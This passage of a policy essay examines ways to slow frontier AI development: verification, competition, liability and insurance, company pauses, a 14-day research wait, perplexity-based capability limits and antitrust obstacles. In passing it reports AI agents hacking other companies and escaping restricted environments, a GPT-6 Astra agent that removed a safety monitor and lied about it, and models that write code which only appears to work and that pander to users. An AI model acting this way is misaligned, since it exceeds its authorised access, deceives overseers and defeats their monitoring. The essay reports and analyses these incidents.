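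Parts of the first step exist. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are. The November export rule also gives overseas data centres a strong reason to find out who their customers are. But the United States introduced that rule to keep chips from China, and China has little reason to trust tracking by an American company. Any list would also need to include smuggled chips and chips made by Huawei. Researchers have proposed ways for chips to record what they were used for without revealing a company's secrets, but no governments use them to check each other.

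A limit on automated research would be even harder to verify, because a company could break it without buying any chips. Someone would have to see how its researchers work. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators do this, but neither the US nor China is likely to admit the other's inspectors to its best laboratories, where they could learn valuable secrets. Each country could appoint its own evaluators and exchange their findings, but each would then have to trust the other's evaluators.

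Verification doesn't have to be perfect, and the United States could accept slower detection than China could. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a company that cheats unnoticed for six months gains three months' worth of work. If the United States began with a lead of about seven months, it would still be ahead after a Chinese company cheated this way, whereas cheating by an American company would leave China about ten months behind. China therefore has more reason to insist on strict inspection, and every American measure that widens the gap makes China's position worse.

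Chan thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and the talks so far give little reason to disagree. A joint minimum testing period before release would be much easier to verify, because both countries can see when a company releases a model. Either country could still use the model in secret before then.

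## The case for relying on competition

Some critics of a slowdown wouldn't want such an agreement even if both countries could verify it, because they think rivalry makes AI safer. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented much of this argument on 10 August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He published it days after a Meta model had hacked another company, as Chan and Ortutay noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026).

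### Rivals as a check on power

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court with a bad case, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, he expects people and companies with different AI agents to check one another, especially if several developers build models with different values. He thinks the most dangerous thing a leading developer can do is train a powerful model and keep it for itself, however responsible its reasons sound. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* also calls the safer future "one where power is broadly distributed".

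The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues share the worry about concentrated power, which they put among the five most severe AI risks, alongside competitive dynamics. They thought pragmatic precautions would bring the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics down to 10% or less, but leave the chance from concentrated power above 10%. If they are right, a government that calmed the race by leaving one developer in charge might make things worse.

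Platformer objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds power, when the more urgent question is whether anyone can control these systems. The lawyer example assumes that each lawyer works for its client. If developers can't make their models work for their users, more developers means more sources of the same failure.

Zuckerberg also concedes that recursive self-improvement could destroy the balance. He says a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of computing. A developer with 1% of the world's computing power would then have slightly more intelligence at its disposal than everyone else combined. His simplest solution is for several developers to reach this stage at about the same time. But in a runaway loop even a six-month gap can grow enormously, so they might have to reach it within weeks of each other. Although he opposes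 slowing down, Zuckerberg also agrees with premise 3, saying that any developer that doesn't devote substantial computing power to self-improvement "will inherently fall behind".

### Customers who can leave

In September, Zuckerberg wrote that people "won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", so developers have a strong incentive to fix misalignment. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, similarly thought companies should stop if they found their products unsafe, and otherwise "run as fast as they can". Zuckerberg gave the example of Muse, which Meta delayed for several months to work on safety and security without asking its rivals to wait, according to Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. Even Amodei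 has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025).

This works well for faults that customers notice. A company whose AI agent keeps deleting the wrong files will look for another agent. But Miles Brundage, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), points out that AI systems sometimes produce code that people are likely to accept as a solution, even though it doesn't solve the problem. They also pander to users' biases. Customers who can't detect these faults will still pay for the systems that have them.

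Zuckerberg believes that once billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved alignment with those people's interests. Users' satisfaction would be good evidence of how the agents handle everyday tasks, but much weaker evidence of how they would act in situations that no user had created. Similarly, watching the strawberry-picking robot in a strawberry field wouldn't show what it would do near red peppers.

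Buyers' behaviour in 2026 gives little support to the idea that they punish incidents. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors its growth had sped up after it launched GPT-6 Astra, which came less than two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was raising money when it made that claim, and it had also cut some prices. Anthropic, which had disclosed four incidents of its own, had 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year by the end of September, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025. *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue then rose by $10 billion in October, to $81 billion.

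Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when it made those disclosures. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mainly blames the quality of its models, since users disliked several versions of Claude and were impressed by Astra. Nobody knows how much either company would have sold without the incidents. A small loss of sales might not show in these figures, but a large one probably would.

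### What investors paid for

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its filing devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks, among them "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Investors still paid $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and the price rose 17% on the first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Some investors had lowered their valuations of Anthropic during the autumn, but The Paypers links this to a briefing on the company's finances and a fall in technology shares.

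The sale is good evidence that warnings and past incidents don't stop investors from funding a developer. We can't tell from it whether investors reward safety, because Anthropic's reputation for caution may have raised the price. Incidents may also be costly. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) says Altman signalled that OpenAI would not go ahead with its own IPO while safety risks were mounting. By October, though, the company was seeking new money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

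Share prices are almost no guide to the risk of human extinction. Thezvi jokes that if Anthropic kills everyone, its shares and bonds will perform identically. An investor who correctly predicts extinction can't profit from being right, so has little reason to trade on the prediction.

AI developers also partly share a reputation. Anthropic warned in its filing that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation, as Boston 25 News reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careless company would bear only part of the penalty for its own accident, so developers have a reason to police one another but less reason to be careful themselves.

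### Open models and defence

Zuckerberg applies his argument about lawyers to hacking. If one person had a superhuman hacking system, almost no computer would be safe, but if everyone had one, defenders could find and repair weaknesses first. He says widely used open-source software has become more secure because more people look for its faults. He adds that law enforcement and the military would have more computing power than criminals and could get more out of the same model. On the day his essay came out, Meta said it was releasing the weights of its Muse Glimmer model and would soon do the same for a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Gan's model separately gives some support to openness, since companies that published every finding immediately would have no lead to race for.

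The argument is fairly strong for software, because a company can send a fix to millions of machines within days. But even with software, defenders need a head start. Zuckerberg implicitly accepts this when he proposes that developers give the government unfinished models so that engineers can protect critical systems before the models are released.

The case for competition is weaker where defence takes longer than attack. A new disease can spread while factories are still making the vaccine. James Fearon argues in his chapter of the RAND collection that the main threat from AGI is that it could help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or turn societies against themselves. Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, and that governments can control materials more easily than knowledge. He would change the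 strategy if harmful cases began to appear. But Meta can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so the change would affect only later models.

### What delay costs

A slowdown also delays whatever good AI would do. Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, set out to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and he now expects AI to make that possible much sooner. People who die during a delay never get those benefits. And if the next generation of AI would make a country 5% richer, getting it a year late would cost the country about 5% of a year's income.

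The strength of this argument against delay depends on how much danger the delay would remove. Suppose better AI would save a million lives a year, and a slowdown postpones that by one year. With about 8 billion people alive, the slowdown saves more lives than are lost by waiting, on average, if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. For someone who puts that chance at 5%, the extra year would need to remove only one four-hundredth of the danger. If AI would save 10 million lives a year, it would need to remove one fortieth. The lives lost by waiting are therefore a strong argument against delay for people who think the danger is negligible, or that safety researchers would learn nothing from the extra time, and a much weaker one for everyone else.

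Slowing AI development may also sacrifice fewer benefits than it seems. Amodei estimated in September that companies were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value available from existing AI, so they could keep finding benefits even if developers stopped improving their models. He gave no calculation, and he wasn't proposing a complete stop. City Journal made a similar observation when GPT-4 was OpenAI's latest model, although it opposed a pause. Slow adoption and clinical trials also hold back new medical treatments. Zuckerberg himself wants regulators to approve treatments faster, which they could do without a faster AI race.

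### Whether speed brings clarity

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster progress could make war less likely. She thinks governments are most likely to miscalculate in the "pre-AGI zone", when they know powerful AI is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. A government that can't tell whether a rival's new system is for defence or attack will assume the worst and build up its own, and the rival will then do the same. AI makes this cycle worse because it is harder to count than missiles.

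Getting through this period quickly would leave less time for a mistake. Kreps also expects AGI to help governments misread each other less often. They could use it to simulate a crisis, for example to see how a blockade might affect another country's politics.

She assumes that governments and rival companies can see enough test results and computing use to follow one another's progress, and that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If she is right about the timing, moving faster could remove a decade or more of uncertainty. But Brundage predicts in the same volume that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. On his timetable, moving faster could shorten the wait only a little.

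The assumption about openness is also doubtful, because companies in a close race have good reasons to hide their progress. Kreps admits that a country that opens up while its rival stays secret could be at a disadvantage. Her historical example is the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, but the United States had the atomic bomb throughout that period. The bomb's arrival did not bring clarity, and AGI's might not either. Kreps still makes a good case for openness, but openness doesn't require a faster race.

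### Making developers pay

Liability is supposed to make a company account for the danger it poses to outsiders. If courts make a developer pay for the harm it causes, the developer should take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. This fails when the damage exceeds what the company can pay.

Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi. Suppose a developer with the same total, $131.7 billion, has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and could take a precaution that halves that chance. The table shows the most that the precaution would be worth to the public and to the company.

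| Damage from the disaster | Worth to the public | Worth to the company |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 million | $5 million |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $659 million |
| $10 trillion | $50 billion | $659 million |

A $2 billion precaution would be well worth it for the public in the last two cases, but the company would skip it. Shareholders can lose the value of their shares as well as the company's cash, and investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. That raises the limit on what they can lose, but a million deaths, at $10 million a life, would come to $10 trillion, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue.

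Insurance could in theory close the gap, but no insurer is able to pay for the whole disaster. One that could would charge for the whole risk, and charge less to a company that took precautions. Reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, while specialists estimate the largest developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic said in its filing that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

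The problem is partly that AI failures can happen together. Car insurers can predict their costs because most crashes are unrelated, but a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by aicentral in *The coverage gap*, thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, but not a failure of that kind. Some people in the industry want the government to cover the largest losses. That would help victims, but it would make taxpayers pay for risks that developers chose to take.

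Insurers have started to examine AI safety. According to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), they ask for evaluation results and rules for human oversight, and often test a model in simulations before covering it, as a kind of audit. But many are also preparing to withdraw coverage. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 exclusions for generative AI that insurers had filed across 49 states by mid-2026. One standard version removes cover for injuries and property damage caused by the technology, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Such an exclusion applies equally to careful and careless developers. So far, there is clearer evidence that insurers are avoiding AI risk than that they are rewarding safety.

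Defenders of liability and insurance can reply that most harms will be much smaller than a catastrophe, and that some will happen before one. A solar company is already seeking more than $110 million from Google over false statements in Google's AI search results, a sum Google can easily pay. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, in National Law Review, notes that insurers also excluded cyberattacks from ordinary policies before they built a separate market for them. If courts and insurers make developers pay for early break-ins, developers may build better containment before they need it for a more dangerous system.

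This is the best case for liability, but courts usually award damages for the harm done, not for what an accident reveals about future danger. The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, so the award would be small, even if the next swarm could do far more. Liability may also lead developers to spend money on the wrong problem. A company that pays damages for false search results learns to check facts, which won't help it detect a model that hides its aims.

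### Which harms competition can discipline

Competition works best when customers notice a fault, suffer from it themselves and can switch to another product. Unreliable agents, poor privacy and many ordinary mistakes meet these conditions. Liability can also give developers a reason to avoid harming people who aren't their customers, as long as the victims can trace the harm to a developer that is able to pay. Rival developers also make it harder for one company to dominate, provided none of them gets a runaway research loop.

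These conditions mostly fail for the possible decisive points that begin inside a company. Customers can't see whether a developer has let AI take over its research, and they may prefer the better models that result. Customers may also keep paying for a model that is deceiving its makers, because it still does their work well. An escaped swarm of AIs would hurt people who had never bought anything from its developer, and the damage could exceed what the developer could pay.

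OpenAI, which favours spreading power widely, doesn't rely on competition alone either. In *Our principles*, it expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". During those periods, rivals would have to stop trying to get ahead of one another.

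## Whether developers can restrain themselves

A developer can slow down without a law requiring it. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed some of their own work in 2026, and Anthropic's founders started the company partly because they believed a careful developer could lead its rivals to be more careful.

### The race to the top

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains this "race to the top" mainly through hiring. Many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says that once a few have, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Rivals can also copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

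Because this depends on competition for staff and sales, it should work best for practices that cost little. A company that loses two good researchers because it publishes no risk reports can solve the problem by publishing one. It would have to lose many more before a six-month delay would be worthwhile.

Amodei gives no figures for how often rivals changed course, and he is describing his own company's influence. Thezvi likes the idea, but worries that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Rivals would then get a false impression of what recruits care about.

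A more serious difficulty, which Amodei concedes, is that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and adds that a company can still raise standards from behind, though less powerfully. thezvi thinks that weakens the case for leading. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he sees little benefit in pulling others up to them if doing so speeds up the race. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic has sped up the field or made its rivals safer.

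Rivals copied some practices quickly in 2026. When Amodei promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In November, Microsoft published a technical score for its latest model soon after OpenAI published its own scores. Both steps require a company to give up some secrecy, but neither requires it to slow down. Anthropic, however, lowered standards in February by dropping its pause pledge.

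### What the companies held back

The table lists the main cases of restraint at the two companies. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and pretraining is the earlier, larger stage in which a model learns to predict text.

| Company | What it held back | When | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of Claude Mythos | February to June | Releases of other Claude models |
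| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Work towards GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing on 3 September |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced 31 August | The launch of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
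| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Sales of existing models |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Reported on 28 September | Development, which had reached GPT-6.2 by November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | The launch of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November |
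| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November, with no end date | Sales of existing models |

The August entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

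The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it ended its September pause on 1 October, restarting reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The company didn't announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks the public had no way of knowing.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's set-up, which let them move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses and found no route to the internet that agents could easily use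 while hiding from its monitors.

That is a lot to achieve in 11 days. It also means that two months after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had been training its most capable models behind barriers that its agents could get through. The repairs dealt more with containment than with the models' behaviour. In October, OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

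Anthropic's pretraining delay is different because, by Amodei's account, no incident or suspected incident prompted it. The company decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and protection against theft. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It has also delayed full internal use of one frontier model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company's pause in general releases is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

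*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. Six weeks is still far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei wanted in September for alignment work.

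### How much a 14-day wait slows research

Anthropic also announced a rule aimed directly at recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. It can still use the model for alignment, security and other safety work. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and a small first step, and says the company may lengthen the wait. He would like the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

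The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the offer almost too small to discuss. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Anthropic builds six more generations of Claude between the start of full RSI and the point at which it could no longer stop its own AI. A 14-day wait for each would add up to 84 days.

Häggström makes a generous assumption here, as he points out himself, which is that no progress happens during the waits. In practice, Anthropic can continue its research with the previous model. The wait therefore costs only the difference between what researchers achieve with the old model and what they would have achieved with the new one. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one did, then a wait of *w* days delays the next generation by

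w × (1 − 1/s)

as long as the wait ends before the next model is finished.

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.3 days | 10 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 54 days |

With a 20% improvement per generation, six waits would gain 14 days instead of 84. METR found that the speed of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled over a period that included several new models, so the top row is probably closest to the present. The rule would slow Anthropic most if each model were a huge improvement on the last, which is when researchers would most need time to examine it. Even then, 14 days is little time to find out whether a model has been hiding something.

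The exemption could reduce the effect further. Suppose researchers use a new model to build a tool that finds errors in training code. The tool makes training more secure but also faster, and Anthropic decides whether building it counts as safety work.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could check such decisions. Amodei begins his case for them with an admission that Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*: Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator inside the company could notice what was missing.

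METR had already started its assessment of Anthropic when Amodei made his promise. It worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to the newsletter Tech Trenches. METR and the safety group Redwood Research also reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes by 22 October, The Straits Times reports.

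Thezvi praises both companies for letting evaluators in, but says neither has given them the full employee-like access it promised. He thinks this is mostly to protect intellectual property. Even a company with no wrongdoing to hide has secrets its rivals would love to learn, and protecting them during an evaluation is expensive and annoying.

That is an obstacle to finding subtle problems in a model, but checking whether a company has slowed down requires much less access. An evaluator would need to see when a training run started, which jobs used a new model in its first two weeks, and how much computing power those jobs took. The evaluator could publish a short statement that revealed none of the company's methods. If evaluators at both companies did this, each company would know whether its rival was keeping its word, which is what Fudenberg and Koh's pacing companies need to know.

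### An accord without penalties

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it is voluntary and no court could enforce it.

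A signatory that ignores the accord therefore faces no fine and can keep selling its models. The FTC might still act against it, since the agency has often treated broken privacy promises as deception and could try the same with safety promises. But a company can avoid that by promising little or by openly withdrawing from the accord.

The accord's main achievement may be that it includes Meta and xAI, which have shown less interest in slowing down than Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta and xAI now at least accept in writing that an outsider should check their controls. Thezvi, writing about audits and risk reports in general, doubts that they will restrain a company that doesn't want to be restrained. He can't see how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. He adds that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another as its real policy.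 An auditor can report that a company is complying only in form, but the accord doesn't require anyone to act on the finding.

### Limits on how capable AI becomes

OpenAI made a more ambitious proposal on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. At the first threshold, it would have to show that people could still monitor what the models were doing.

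According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman and Brockman think humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control, and they ask every frontier developer to make the same commitment.

A capability limit needs a measure of capability, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, used alongside other tests. Its chief scientist made the case a week earlier (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity measures how surprised it is by the tokens that do come next. To calculate it, researchers take the probability *p* that the model gave to each correct token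 and average the logarithms:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gives one correct token a probability of 50% and the next a probability of 12.5%. The average of the two negative natural logarithms is 1.39, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

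OpenAI published scores from tests on unseen parts of its internal code, and The Vanguard USA lists several of them. Thezvi reports the score from Microsoft in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The last column, calculated from the scores assuming natural logarithms, shows the typical probability the model gave to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
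|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| The OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% |

Small improvements in the score have thus come with large changes in what models can do. Pachocki wants developers to commit to a common limit and not cross it until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He thinks that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that safety work might not keep up.

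A perplexity limit has an important advantage over the usual proposal, a limit on computing power, because it would also cover gains from better training methods, as long as they showed up in pretraining. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, considers perplexity a natural measure to limit in many possible pacing agreements.

But many improvements come after pretraining. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges in a list of weaknesses reproduced in Mint's *Explained*. According to thezvi, OpenAI's own perplexity scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are about the same, although the models are nearly three years apart. A limit at roughly GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed almost everything OpenAI achieved in that time. It would also give companies a reason to shift effort from pretraining to the kinds of training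 it didn't cover.

Comparing companies' models is difficult too, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way and tests on different data. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's only because it uses the same tokens and OpenAI let it use the same test. Researchers at Google DeepMind also point out that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is unpredictable however clever the reader. Near that minimum, Pachocki expects tiny improvements in the score to mean large gains in intelligence, so regulators or companies would have to set thresholds very close together.

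Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to those that didn't. The education technologist Stephen Downes considers the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits (*People must remain in control of the future*, 2026). He is right that nothing in it would stop a training run today. Altman calls it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

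The published scores are more useful than the proposal. They gave OpenAI's competitors a clearer view of its progress, and they give anyone who later wants to set a limit a starting point. Anthropic had not published its own scores when thezvi wrote. He thinks securities law may be part of the reason, since Anthropic is in a quiet period until 14 December after selling shares.

### Whether the delay is real

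Those shares have also made people suspicious of Anthropic's pretraining delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that a fake pause would be so flagrant that an employee would probably expose it. The risk of exposure gives some protection against an outright lie, but less against Anthropic describing an ordinary gap in its schedule as a delay.

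Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei's essay came out. Tech Trenches checked the essay against the S-1, the company's filing for the share sale. In that filing, dated 26 October, Anthropic had already said that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect it better against theft. Anthropic listed this among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

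So Anthropic didn't invent the delay after the listing to improve its image. A false statement in an S-1 can also lead to lawsuits, which is why even Tech Trenches believes the company postponed something. The filing doesn't prove that the delay is as long as Amodei says, or that safety is the only reason for it. According to thezvi, Anthropic also told investors in the S-1 that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Anthropic therefore disclosed a specific delay but warned investors not to expect a general slowdown.

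Tech Trenches says that Anthropic's warnings keep coming close to its product launches and fundraising, though it admits that it can't prove anyone planned this. The timing is weak evidence of planning. Anthropic launched models on 1 September, 22 September and 9 November, filed its S-1 on 26 October and listed on 19 November. Any warning that autumn would have looked well timed, because every day was within 17 days of one of these events.

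The share price is also weak evidence. It rose by about 7% on the morning the essay came out, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, and investors had known about the delay for a month. The products that bring in money had also launched on time. Critics have a stronger case when they say that Anthropic gave up little current revenue than when they call the delay a publicity stunt.

Voluntary disclosure has been unreliable at other companies too. According to KTVU, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026, and Google reported this about four months later, on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it. A company could probably keep quiet about a broken promise on training for even longer.

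### Why Anthropic won't simply stop

Häggström wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally and draw attention to the danger. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever competitors do. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

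RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, puts the company's reasoning into numbers. Suppose the outcome has an 80% chance of being good if Anthropic leads and 60% if someone else does, so that stopping alone would lower the chance by 20 percentage points. Häggström's proposal then makes sense only if stopping might change what the others do. If a worldwide halt would raise the chance to 95%, Anthropic would need to be more than 57% confident that stopping would lead to one.

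Nobody knows the real numbers, and the comparison depends heavily on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals, which is what a company is least able to judge fairly about itself. If OpenAI's leaders think OpenAI is the safer company, both companies will keep going for the sake of safety. Thezvi similarly complains that Amodei promises to stop without explaining why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how he would find out in time if he were wrong.

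### What the law lets rivals agree

Two companies that would both prefer to slow down could try to agree to do so, but American competition law makes this risky. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) describe Amodei's September essay as a call for the industry to slow capability development until safety research can catch up. A private agreement between competitors to do that would delay better products for customers, which is the kind of harm the law exists to prevent.

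The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those to fix prices or limit output, and judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Companies that lose can owe their victims three times the damage, and executives who fix prices can go to prison.

Good intentions are not enough for a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves and argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had chosen competition, and a trade group can't overrule that choice by claiming that competition is unsafe. An AI company that defended a joint slowdown by arguing that racing is dangerous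 would be making a very similar argument.

Agreements about the pace of technology have led to antitrust cases before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled. In 2019 it investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California on stricter emissions limits than the federal government wanted. It dropped the case within months, but the investigation showed that a government hostile to an agreement can create legal trouble for the companies involved, even when the agreement is meant to serve the public.

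How the law would treat AI pacing depends on the form it takes:

- Anthropic can delay its own training or wait 14 days on its own decision.
- Companies can jointly ask Congress for a law that slows all of them, because the courts protect petitions to the government.
- A common safety test, open to every developer and run by an independent body, would probably survive if its benefits outweighed any harm to competition.
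- A promise between OpenAI and Anthropic that neither will train a model beyond a certain perplexity looks much more like a limit on output. No court has ruled on such a case.

Even a public offer to slow down if rivals do the same carries some legal risk, because the FTC has treated certain invitations to collude as unlawful even when nobody accepted them. The law therefore discourages companies from making the conditional promises that would help most in a coordination game.

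The government could remove much of the antitrust problem without creating a new regulator. Congress could exempt safety agreements that an agency has approved. The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors, and federal officials used it to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic in 2020. Officials would have to decide that pacing AI fits the law's purpose of national defence, and the Trump administration has shown no sign of wanting to. Antitrust law is a real obstacle to a private agreement between companies, but it is a poor excuse for failing to take steps that a company could take alone.

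### When restraint would last

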